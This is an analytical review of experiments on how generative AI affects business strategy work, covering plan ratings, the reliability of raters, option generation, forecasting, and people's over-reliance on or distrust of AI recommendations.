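The gain for experienced managers comes from comparing 57 people who used the agents with 59 who worked alone. Its p-value is 0.046, or 0.054 in a second analysis in the online appendix. Camuffo and colleagues estimated the effects of two systems on eight outcomes in four overlapping subgroups, which makes 64 estimates, eight of them for expert-rated quality. If AI had no effect on anyone and those eight estimates were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

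Two results support the finding. Among experienced managers, those who used the agents also received higher plan ratings from the AI models (p = 0.03). The agents' effect also differed between experienced and less experienced managers by 0.55 points. This is a fairly large gap, about 2.4 times the *standard error*, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. Comparing the two groups directly tests whether the benefit depends on experience, and the result would be persuasive if the authors had planned it as their only test.

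The evidence that experienced managers need agents in particular is much weaker. They gained 0.42 points with the agents and 0.20 with ordinary GPT-4o, and the 0.22-point difference is no larger than the standard error of either figure. The phrase "without confidence inflation" also fits the numbers poorly. Experienced managers who used the agents raised their confidence by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 for all participants. The phrase may instead mean that better plans justified the extra confidence, but nobody can check that without knowing how the ventures would have turned out.

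PhD holders' own estimates of success rose by 8.4 points with the agents (p < 0.001), a firmer result that is unlikely to be a product of the many comparisons. But their confidence did not rise on the seven-point scale, so the finding depends on how confidence is measured. General AI seems to have helped them more, since experts rated their chance of success almost 16 points higher after they used it. With the agents, 64% of PhD holders asked only one question, compared with 34% with general AI, which fits the idea that they accepted a familiar-looking theory without working on it. However, each AI arm had only 36 PhD holders.

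The result for this small group is also uncertain because the two experts divided the texts between them. One expert rated 53% of the revised plans by PhD holders who had used the agents, but 31% of those by PhD holders who had used general AI. If one expert was stricter than the other, that may explain part of the apparent difference between the two systems.

The experiment also excluded 373 of the 1,349 people who started (28%) for giving contradictory answers about their work experience or trust in AI, submitting spam, or misunderstanding the video. Exclusions reportedly did not differ by arm, so the comparison between arms is probably fair. But the people who remained were more attentive than those excluded, so the experiment reveals little about careless users, who may be the most likely to accept a poor plan.

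### How far raters can be trusted

Since both experts never rated the same text, nobody knows how closely they would have agreed. What Camuffo and colleagues could measure was how well the experts agreed with two AI models, OpenAI's o4-mini and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each of which rated every plan ten times. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which compares how often two raters give the same score with how often they would do so by chance:

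κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each use the scores 1 to 5 equally often, they will agree on 20% of plans by chance, and a kappa of 0.1 means that they agree on 28%. For overall quality, the kappa was 0.15 between the experts and Claude, and 0.06 between the experts and o4-mini. Agreement between the two models was also low, at 0.07.

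Kappa can be low even when raters rank plans similarly, because it counts a 3 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Here, the experts used the whole scale, while the models' average scores clustered around 3. When Camuffo and colleagues grouped the scores into low, medium and high, the kappa between the experts and the models' average rose to 0.29. The *correlation* between their scores, which runs from −1 to 1 and allows for different uses of the scale, was 0.74 for the first versions of the plans.

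The experiment measures improvement, however, and the correlation for improvement was only 0.43. Raters agreed fairly well on who had written a good plan, but much less on whether a given plan had improved. Experts' scores for the same person sometimes moved by 3 or 4 points after one revision. Some of that movement is probably noise, especially since a different expert sometimes rated the second version.

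The three groups disagreed even more about the chance of success. The average estimate was 63% among participants before any AI help, 37% among the experts and 19% among the AI models. The highest and lowest averages differ by 44 points, while the largest average effect of AI on any of these estimates is about 6 points. Nobody built the ventures, so there is no way to tell which group was closest.

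Random disagreement does less damage than one might expect. If a rater is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh for no particular reason, the errors largely cancel out in an average over 300 plans. They make a real effect harder to detect but do not create a false one. The danger comes from errors that affect one arm more than the other. A simple model of a rating is

rating = plan quality + *b* × fluency + random error

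where *b* is how much the rater rewards smooth writing. With enough plans, the difference in average ratings between an AI arm and a human arm approaches the difference in plan quality plus *b* times the difference in fluency. A larger sample does nothing to remove the second part. In the BCG strategy case it appears to have been large and positive while the quality of the decisions fell.

Research on how people judge text suggests that *b* is often above zero. Wu and Aji (2025) had human raters, including experts, and language models score deliberately flawed machine-written answers. Both groups scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers the plausible explanation that raters look for shortcuts, and fluency takes less effort to judge than facts do. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based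 Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that models choosing between two texts have a notable bias towards the longer one. None of these studies concerned business strategy, but a strategy expert with a thousand plans to read and no facts to check them against has at least as much reason to take shortcuts.

An AI model may give higher ratings to text that a similar model helped to write. In the two experiments, AI raters did not favour AI-assisted plans more than people did, although people may favour them too. GPT-4 also scored the BCG shoe exercise, and it gave unaided consultants an average of 7.10, compared with 4.38 from the MBA students. But the gains from AI help were slightly smaller in GPT-4's scores, at 1.22 and 1.35 points, than in the students' scores. In the food-waste experiment, the gain from general AI was about a fifth of a standard deviation whether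 experts or AI models did the rating.

Most of the Bocconi team behind the food-waste experiment have since studied AI raters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that small choices, such as how to phrase the prompt or which model to use, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn that when the criteria are vague, a model may reward fluency or promotional language instead of what the researcher wants to measure. They also explain why high accuracy is not enough. For example, half of the plans in each of two equal arms might be good, and an AI rater might judge every unaided plan correctly but mistake 10% of the AI-assisted plans for good ones when they are bad. The rater would be right 95% of the time, but the study would find a 10-point advantage for AI that does not exist.

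The same authors advise against using AI ratings at all where experts disagree for good reasons about what counts as quality. Experts disagree in this way about much of strategy. A more modest use of AI ratings is to compare versions of the same plan. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of cybersecurity decisions, a panel of four recent models rated packages of security measures, including identical packages under different names or descriptions. The study uses the scores for comparison and does not assume that they are correct. If a score changes when only the description has changed, the researchers learn something about the rater without knowing how good the package is.

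### When no better measure is available

Researchers who rely on ratings can reply that they have little choice. The food-waste challenge has a five-year horizon, and almost none of the 976 plans will ever become a business. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that BCG itself judges written work by rubric, because no single answer is correct. Boards also have to choose between plans before anyone knows the results, so they could make few strategic decisions without acting on expert judgement.

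Expert ratings carry some information. Unaided consultants who chose the right brand scored higher than those who chose the wrong one, even though the graders did not know which brand was right. Experts and AI models also broadly agreed on which food-waste plans were weak. Ratings can therefore help screen out poor plans, particularly when their writers had similar help and write in a similar way.

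Expert ratings are least reliable for testing whether AI improves a plan, because AI also changes how the plan is written. Researchers can reduce this problem without waiting five years to see how a decision turns out. An editor could put every plan into the same plain format before the experts read it. Experts could also score separate qualities independently, as Wu and Aji propose, so that a clear style cannot make up for a factual mistake. Giving raters the evidence that the planner had, and time to study it, would also help. Scoring plans in a simulation or against known outcomes avoids relying on readers' impressions, but suits fewer kinds of decision.

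Expert ratings may be better at predicting whether a plan will win approval than whether it will lead to a good decision, because boards and investors read the same prose as the raters. A well-written case for the Swedish oven maker's losing plan to build in Poland immediately could impress both the experts and the board.

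## Does AI change which options and futures planners consider?

Before an expert rates a plan, its writer has decided what the problem is, which options to consider and how each would probably turn out. AI can change all of these judgements. Mistakes in them are hard to correct later because, for example, a board cannot choose an option that nobody listed.

### Before the choice

*Framing* is deciding what the problem is. If the director of the Swedish oven maker asks how to enter Poland, every option will be about Poland. If she asks how the firm could grow, the options might include entering Denmark, starting a repair business or making a cheaper oven. An AI system could suggest the wider question. It could also answer the narrow question in so much detail that nobody thinks to ask another.

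Next, the planner lists options, which is part of what Csaszar and colleagues call search. AI can suggest 30 ways to enter the Polish market in a minute, but the list may contain only five distinct ideas, or the same 30 that a competitor received.

She then forecasts the result of each option. AI might point out a risk she had overlooked, such as a weaker Polish currency making Swedish ovens more expensive. Or it might only extend last year's growth into next year and give the figure to one decimal place, which would make the forecast look more precise than it is.

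At every stage she relies on a *mental representation*, her simplified picture of the problem. Its *breadth* is the number of kinds of consideration it contains. Its *depth* is the amount of detail within each kind, which researchers measure as the average number of points per kind. If the director notes only that Poland has many bakeries and that their number is growing, her representation has a breadth of one and a depth of two, because both points concern market size. If she adds that German rivals already sell there and that her service engineers refuse to travel, she has four points of three kinds, so breadth rises to three and depth falls to 1.33.

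In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) argue that adding depth usually takes less effort than adding breadth. Someone who has just thought of a large home market will easily think of a large foreign one, but has to drop that line of thought to consider rivals. The researchers therefore expected time pressure to narrow people's thinking and AI to broaden it.

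### Broader and shallower lists

Their experiment had 348 participants, recruited through Prolific, who had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. Each person watched pitch videos by two technology start-ups from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They listed the pros and cons of each start-up from an investor's point of view, then picked the one they expected to be more successful.

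The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without a chatbot running on GPT-4o (November 2024 version), and with or without a time limit. Those with a limit had three minutes to watch each video and list the pros and cons, then 20 seconds to choose. The researchers used AI models to sort the pros and cons into ten categories, such as market size, costs and value to the customer, and checked a sample by hand. They counted categories separately for each start-up, so the maximum breadth was 20.

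| Condition | People | Breadth | Depth | Information overload | Picked the successful start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, no AI | 87 | 4.10 | 2.39 | 1.59 | 62% |
| No time limit, GPT-4o | 85 | 9.42 | 1.59 | 2.36 | 66% |
| Time limit, no AI | 105 | 3.23 | 2.43 | 2.36 | 54% |
| Time limit, GPT-4o | 71 | 4.15 | 1.48 | 3.46 | 65% |

Without a time limit, AI more than doubled the number of categories people covered and cut the number of points per category by a third. Multiplying the two averages suggests that people listed roughly 15 points with AI and 10 without it. Under the time limit, AI added less than one category, and the total number of points seems to have fallen from about eight to six. People may have had less time to write because they were reading the chatbot's answers.

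The design of the chatbot explains at least part of the gain in breadth. The researchers had told it to answer any request for pros and cons with ten of each, labelled with the same ten categories they used to score breadth. A participant who copied only the pros for both start-ups would typically have scored 20 for breadth, the maximum, and one for depth. When there was no time limit, the share of points about matters other than the customer, such as costs and competitors, also rose from 17% to 42%, but six of the chatbot's ten categories covered such matters. So the experiment shows that people adopt the structure of an AI's answer, but it is weaker evidence that AI broadens thinking by itself. A printed checklist might have had a similar effect.

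It is also unclear whether AI made people's thinking more varied. AI users' lists were further from the average list of all participants than unaided people's lists were. However, a list that covers many categories will differ from a typical short one whatever its source, and breadth and distance from the average were strongly correlated (0.80). AI users' lists could also have been far from the overall average but similar to one another.

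The extra material had drawbacks. AI users felt more overloaded, and those with AI and unlimited time reported as much overload as people with three minutes and no AI. AI users also felt more time pressure, even without a time limit, and less ownership of their lists. When Kanis and colleagues later tested participants' memory, AI users recalled fewer of the points they had written themselves. The researchers warn managers against "copy-and-paste representations", whose owners do not understand why a given point makes success more or less likely.

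### More options, but which ones?

The Kickstarter task had two fixed options. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial in which 305 MBA students came up with the options themselves. The trial mainly tested whether it matters when AI enters the process.

*LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024) is a plan, registered in advance, for what appears to be the same trial. Students would read a short case about a company with falling profits, work out the causes and list what the company could do. One group would work unaided, another would use a language model for both tasks, and the last would use it only to develop options. Coders who did not know which group a student was in would judge whether each option was strategic, such as leaving a market, or operational, such as renegotiating a supply contract.

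Students with AI listed more options, but those options showed less strategic focus when AI had also helped formulate the problem. This did not happen when AI helped only with later steps. Longer lists alone cannot explain the difference, because both AI groups had help with listing. The INSEAD researchers suggest that an AI's account of the problem anchors the search for options that follows. They developed this explanation from the results, so it still needs its own test, but it is plausible. For example, if planners ask a model why profits are falling, it might list high overtime, frequent discounts and slow deliveries. The planners might then look for ways to fix each of these without considering whether the company should be in that business at all.

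A less focused list of options is not always worse. If focus means the share of options that are strategic, a student who goes from three strategic options out of four to four out of ten has a less focused list but one more strategic option. An operational repair may also be the right response to falling profits. The trial is evidence about what students considered, but nobody knows which of their options would have saved the company.

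Another concern is that everyone who uses AI will get the same longer list. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,053 first-year students at a European university, who wrote advice on how to sell university merchandise to alumni. Students had GPT-4o, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. AI increased the number of ideas in each answer but left their diversity largely unchanged. The training increased diversity both within each answer and between students, even when students had AI. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, and there were only 13 classes, so differences between classes could account for some of these results. The students also had little reason to be original, because the graders gave lower marks to answers that departed from the usual ones.

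Language models clearly favour some strategic options over others. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) describes a study that gave models seven common business dilemmas. Largely regardless of the company described, the models mostly recommended standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, supporting workers with technology over replacing them, and long-term over short-term aims. The study covered seven models, including GPT-5, and 15,000 simulations, according to *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. The researchers coined the term "trendslop" for this kind of advice, which they attribute to the popularity of certain ideas in the models' training text.

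This result doesn't establish that the advice was wrong, though it is worrying for anyone who wants advice fitted to a particular firm. Long-term aims may suit most companies, in which case a good adviser would recommend them most of the time. A sharper test would use pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the firm will run out of cash in ten weeks, and check whether the recommendation changes. The study also measured what models recommend, not what managers do with the recommendations. A model that nearly always recommends standing out can still list a low-price strategy when someone asks for alternatives. Romasanta and colleagues advise leaders to use AI to widen the range of options but make the choice themselves.

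*Artificial intelligence in strategic foresight* (Rohrbeck, Szuppa and Schmidt, 2026), published in the journal *Futures*, follows planners at Siemens, the German industrial group, through two complete cycles of Siemens Professional Education's "Trend Radar". The planners did all the work themselves in 2023 and used generative AI to help in 2025. In the second cycle they analysed 16 outside reports instead of three, compiled a long list of 87 trends instead of 73, and prioritised eight initiatives instead of four. The time needed to draft a trend description fell from about three and a half hours to an hour and a quarter.

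Reading five times as many reports yielded only 19% more trends, so much of the extra reading probably confirmed trends already on the list. That has some value, and participants thought they were less likely to miss something important. They also found it harder to set priorities, because with more options everything began to look relevant.

The Siemens study had no control group. In the two years between the cycles, the planners gained experience and the business world changed, and the planners could have chosen to read more reports even without AI. The figures describe one department's work with AI but can't show how much of the change AI caused. There is also no evidence that the eight initiatives were better than the four, or that the department could pursue eight as well as four.

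The Siemens planners did not use AI to define the scope of the exercise, and they rated AI's value at that stage at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for scanning the reports. The low rating is only their opinion, since they had not tried AI at that stage, but the INSEAD trial gives some reason to think they were right to frame the problem themselves.

### Whether forecasts improve

More considerations should be useful if they help people predict what will happen. Kanis and colleagues could check this because they knew how both start-ups had fared. Vitaloop, which makes a water bottle with a filter, raised its money, delivered its product and later sold it through other retailers. Tidee, which makes a charging and storage unit for power sockets, did none of these things. The researchers confirmed that GPT-4o had no prior knowledge of either company.

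A participant's *foresight* score was 1 for picking Vitaloop and 0 for picking Tidee. Participants also rated each start-up's likelihood of success from 0 to 100, which gave a finer score:

foresight = (Vitaloop's rating − Tidee's rating) ÷ (Vitaloop's rating + Tidee's rating)

Someone who gave Vitaloop 60 and Tidee 40 scored 0.2, and someone who gave the opposite ratings scored −0.2.

With AI, the share of correct picks was 4 percentage points higher without a time limit and 11 points higher with one, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.30 and p = 0.08). On the finer score, AI users did slightly worse without a limit and slightly better with one, though chance could explain both differences. Breadth was almost uncorrelated with picking the right start-up (a correlation of 0.07). This is surprising because, in earlier research with similar tasks, people who took a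 strategy course considered a broader range of factors and also predicted better. Kanis and colleagues think it may matter how people arrive at a broad picture, since students on a course learn to find the factors themselves, while a chatbot user can paste them in.

The non-significant result does not rule out an effect of AI. The two differences in correct picks average about 7 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 17. Kanis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, which here would be a gap of about 24 points. They also report in a note that they repeated the test with another pair of start-ups, which made a milk frother and an electric wagon. For that pair, AI significantly improved both foresight scores under the time limit.

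The exclusions, by contrast, may have made AI look better than it was. The researchers excluded 37% of the people who had both AI and a time limit, but fewer than 8% in each of the other groups. Most of the people excluded from the study had failed to complete the task properly or had never used the chatbot, so the comparison may have left out those who struggled most with AI under pressure. With everyone included, the gap under the time limit shrinks from 11 points to 7.

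The experiment also gave AI little chance to contribute knowledge. The chatbot had instructions to use only the transcript of each pitch, so it could reorganise what participants had just heard but could not tell them how similar products had sold. A manager using an ordinary chatbot would not have this restriction. These limits make the study poor evidence that AI cannot improve foresight, though it is decent evidence that a longer list of factors does not automatically do so.

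Everyone in the main experiment also judged the same pair of products. If GPT-4o tended to favour products that sound good for the environment, its users would have picked the water bottle more often and appeared to have better foresight. Solving this problem would require more pairs rather than more participants.

An experiment with share prices has the same weakness. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports on some 300 managers and executives who forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price one month ahead. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Everyone saw a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups without AI or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, before everyone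 forecast again. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first ones, while the other group's were more accurate.

The experiment, with 300 managers, gives good evidence that consulting ChatGPT raised forecasts and group discussion lowered them. The finding about accuracy is much less secure, because it depends on one share, one month and one final price. To use invented figures, if the average first forecast was $140 and the price ended the month at $135, the ChatGPT users' average would have gone from $5 too high to about $10 too high, and the discussion groups' average from $5 too high to about $3 too high. If the price had ended at $150, the same revisions would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate and the discussion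 groups less accurate.

The comparison also lacks a group that reconsidered alone, which would have shown what ChatGPT added. The $7.31 gap between the groups is the effect of consulting ChatGPT instead of colleagues, and some of it comes from the caution that colleagues encouraged. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly advise combining AI with discussion, but they didn't test whether groups can correct ChatGPT's answer by discussing it.

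They also report that ChatGPT made people overconfident, which they measured by whether people gave forecasts with decimals. This would fit the rise in confidence that Camuffo and colleagues found among managers who planned with AI. But decimals are an indirect sign of overconfidence, since someone may copy a figure such as $142.37 from a chatbot without believing the forecast is that precise.

Other research gives a reason to expect excessive optimism beyond this one share. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models extend recent trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges for future returns were too narrow. Nvidia had risen sharply before the managers' experiment, and the version of ChatGPT they used had no live market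 data, so it is plausible that the model projected the rise forward and its users followed. Whether this tendency harms business planning depends on what a firm is forecasting. Demand for a product can grow steadily for years, and extending the trend works well until that growth stops.

Another risk is that planners who use AI will make the same errors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found in a tournament that some models forecast well by themselves, but it describes the use of AI as a shift from errors particular to each person towards errors built into the model. If colleagues have all consulted the same model before a discussion, the discussion may not cancel out their errors, and they may agree because they share those errors.

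### What a longer list is worth

A wider choice helps only a planner who can pick out the good options, and a longer list may itself make picking harder. In the simplest case,

chance of choosing the best option = chance that it is on the list × chance of picking it if it is there

Suppose the oven maker's director, working alone, lists the best option half the time and picks it in 60% of those cases, so she chooses it 30% of the time overall. If AI raises the chance that it is on her list to 80% and she picks as well as before, she chooses it 48% of the time. But if the longer list overwhelms her and she picks the best option in only 35% of the cases where it is listed, she chooses it 28% of the time, slightly less often than without AI. With AI, she has to pick it in more than 37.5% of those cases to do better than she did alone.

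The studies of AI help cover only parts of this question. The INSEAD and Siemens studies found longer lists of options with AI, but neither could establish whether the best option was on them. Kanis and colleagues measured how people chose, but only between two fixed options, so AI could not add any. It is therefore reasonable to believe that AI lengthens lists, but its effect on the final choice remains uncertain. Reports of overload and of trouble setting priorities suggest that choosing may well get harder.

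Picking is harder still when a bad option looks like a good one. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* makes a similar distinction for analogies, which strategists often use when they have little data. It separates finding earlier cases that might apply from matching the right one to the problem, and a badly chosen case can lead to a costly mistake. An AI system might remind the director of ten companies that expanded abroad, but she would be worse off for the reminder if she copied one that succeeded because a large customer at home moved with it.

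Extra options are worth more when a firm can test them cheaply, because it then depends less on judging them correctly in advance. Their value also depends on which mistake the firm would otherwise make. If the director had never thought of the distributor trial and would have stayed out of Poland, adding the trial to her list is worth 2.5 million euros on average, provided the board adopts it. Ten more options would probably not have helped if the board had already seen the trial and rejected it.

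## Do people follow bad AI recommendations and reject good ones?

A board with a good option available can still choose badly, either by approving a bad AI recommendation without checking it or by rejecting a good one because it came from a machine. Psychologists documented both mistakes long before people began using chatbots for strategy.

### From cockpits to chatbots

The study of automation bias began in aviation, where researchers found that pilots sometimes acted on a false computer warning that their own instruments contradicted, and sometimes missed a fault because the computer gave no warning. Similarly, people who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas can miss a cancer that the software failed to mark. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found automation bias in experts as well as novices,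 and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, an AI system advises the Swedish oven maker to lease a Polish warehouse for five years, and the board signs the lease even though its own sales report shows that the nearest bakeries have just bought new ovens. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system didn't flag a problem. If the AI lists eight risks of the distributor trial but leaves out that the distributor also sells a German rival's ovens, the director may not look for other risks, though she might have asked about rivals if she had written the list herself.

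Experiments with language models mostly count errors of commission (following wrong advice), because these are easy to count when researchers plant the wrong answers. To count errors of omission (missing something the AI left out), researchers would need to know everything a good adviser should have mentioned, which is rarely possible for a real strategy. The experiments may therefore miss much of the harm that AI advice does to plans.

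It is also unclear how far the bias extends to people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the answers and were trying to finish many tasks quickly. The four that found no automation bias all gave specialists a task from their own field. That is encouraging for boards, but it does not fit well with what Parasuraman and Manzey found about experts, and 13 studies that differ in many other ways cannot settle the question.

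### Why people stop checking

Checking a recommendation often takes as much effort as doing the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the summary by reading the passage or studying the explanation, but both were equally hard, and people accepted the AI's answer. An explanation helps more when it is simpler than the task, such as a line drawn through a maze. A written case for entering the Polish market is harder to check, because doing so properly means redoing much of the market research.

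Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor an automated system least carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most directors reading most board papers.

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model can also explain its recommendations, but explanations don't always protect people from bad advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites several studies in which people given wrong AI advice with an explanation made worse decisions, on average, than they would have without AI. A fluent explanation may make people feel that someone has already checked the recommendation.

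An AI's agreement can mislead in a similar way. Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ* reports on MIT research into people who count the same information twice, once as their own knowledge and again when the AI repeats it. If the director tells the AI that Polish bakeries are growing, and it recommends entry for that reason, she may become more confident without having any new evidence.

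When people share responsibility for a plan, it can also go unchecked. The director may assume that the board will examine it, while the board assumes that she already has. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes studies of how automation alters people's sense of responsibility, including two on when drivers take back control of a self-driving car. Little direct evidence shows whether the same thing happens in business planning.

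### Distrust of algorithms

Other research finds the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term with a paper they first circulated in 2014. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall.

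Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers even slightly. Managers might therefore adopt more AI plans if they can edit them, but the edits may not improve the plans.

People can show both automation bias, where they follow bad recommendations, and algorithm aversion, where they reject good ones. Beck and colleagues note that task difficulty and knowledge of AI influence which one dominates, and that people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. The kind of aversion Dietvorst and colleagues studied also depends on people seeing the algorithm make mistakes. A weekly sales forecast will produce visible mistakes within a month, but a bad recommendation to enter a market may take years to look bad, and if the board rejects a good one, nobody sees whether it would have worked.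 Managers may therefore have fewer occasions to lose trust in AI advice on strategy than in AI forecasts.

### GPT-4's verdicts on 48 innovations

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people accepting or rejecting others' proposals, much as a board does. They worked with MIT Solve, which finds and funds social entrepreneurs, and randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health challenge. The 228 evaluators were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 students and recent graduates. Between them they made 3,002 decisions on whether an entry should advance to the next round.

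MIT Solve judges entries on five criteria. Its staff regard three as objective: whether the entry has reached the prototype stage, addresses the challenge and depends on technology. The other two, which they consider subjective, are whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough for outside review. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored every entry on each criterion after seeing examples from the previous year. The researchers required at least 75% on every criterion, so the AI recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries.

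Each evaluator worked, in random order, under two of three conditions: no recommendation, the AI's verdict on each criterion, or the verdicts with written reasons. An on-screen clock counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

| | People alone | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the entry | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreed with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Disagreed with the AI | 46% | 27% | 25% |
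| Agreed when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |

People working alone agreed with 54% of the verdicts without seeing them, so that much agreement would have occurred anyway. People who saw the verdicts overrode about a quarter of them. They overruled 40% of rejections when GPT-4 gave no reasons and 35% when it did, but only 12% of passes in both cases. In interviews, evaluators explained that they often give an entry the benefit of the doubt, whereas GPT-4 had instructions to reject any entry that did not clearly meet the criterion.

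The AI's written reasons had the most effect on subjective judgements. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, unaided evaluators agreed 24% of the time, those who saw only the verdict agreed about 44% of the time, and those who also saw reasons agreed about 55% of the time. For rejections on objective grounds, the figures were 59%, 82% and 79%, so the reasons made no clear difference. Experts responded to the AI about as strongly as students did, even though some of the experts did this work for a living.

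It is harder to tell whether the overrides were right, because Lane and colleagues did not mark each one as right or wrong in this version of the study. They had MIT Solve judges rate the 48 entries on four qualities, then compared the average ratings of the entries that evaluators passed and those they rejected. The table gives the difference. A larger difference means that evaluators were better at picking the entries that judges liked.

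| Judges' rating | People alone | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Evaluators with AI selected better entries on all four expert ratings. Such ratings have their usual weaknesses, but AI could not have raised these scores by improving anyone's prose, because the judges rated the entries and never saw what the evaluators wrote. Lane and colleagues conclude that verdicts alone worked better than verdicts with reasons. The table only weakly supports this, since the two columns differ by at most 0.07 and chance could easily produce such gaps.

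The study's estimates don't quite support its claim that evaluators who engaged more deeply, as measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to override the AI's objective rejections, especially when they had reasons to read. Among people working alone, those who clicked more also rejected more. Among people shown the AI's verdicts and reasons, the link was weaker but ran in the same direction, so those who clicked more still agreed with the AI's rejections slightly more often.

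Later analyses of the experiment are less favourable to written reasons. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues found that people with either kind of AI help did better than people working alone, but that reasons made people follow the AI more without improving the quality of their decisions. They also saw signs that reasons led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the analysis that compares the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Decisions improved when the AI gave only a verdict, but not when it also gave reasons. Reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that the panel would have advanced, and made them less likely to correctly refuse a flawed recommendation,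 which the researchers call a "productive override".

So at least some overrides were right, and written reasons discouraged people from making them. Adding reasons to a verdict brought no benefit in any version, though the versions differ on whether verdicts with reasons are better than no AI at all.

### When accepting most advice is sensible

Evaluators agreed with 75% of the AI's recommendations when they saw its verdicts and reasons, but they agreed with 54% without seeing them, so the increase was only 21 percentage points. In the 2025 figures, the extra agreement came with better selection.

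Careful people would also have a high acceptance rate if the advice were good. If an AI is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer can't tell which five recommendations are wrong, she does best to accept all 100. Whether she should look for a way to tell depends on the stakes. At that error rate, a check that always catches mistakes is worth up to 5% of what a mistake would cost. If mispricing a spare part would cost 200 euros, a check is worth at most 10 euros, perhaps less than the manager's time, so accepting the price unchecked can be reasonable. If a market entry could lose 6 million euros, a check is worth up to 300,000 euros, and accepting the recommendation unchecked would be reckless.

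Only bad recommendations can provide evidence of bias. A study has to show that people accepted advice they could have recognised as wrong, or got cases wrong with AI that they would have got right without it.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants playing a lender were more likely to overrule the most profitable recommendation when they learned that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers. Some of them probably gave up profit on purpose. Similarly, a manager who refuses to close a profitable factory's canteen may understand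 the AI's calculations and still reject its advice.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can look for bias directly by controlling when the advice is wrong. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 Americans extract greenhouse-gas figures from tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten suggested answers, which the researchers fixed in advance instead of using a live AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether correcting an error took extra work, and whether participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

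When people had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Because the extra work was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that people accept bad advice partly to save effort. It also suggests that a firm makes a mistake if it requires a written justification for rejecting the AI's plan but not for approving it, because disagreeing then takes more effort than agreeing.

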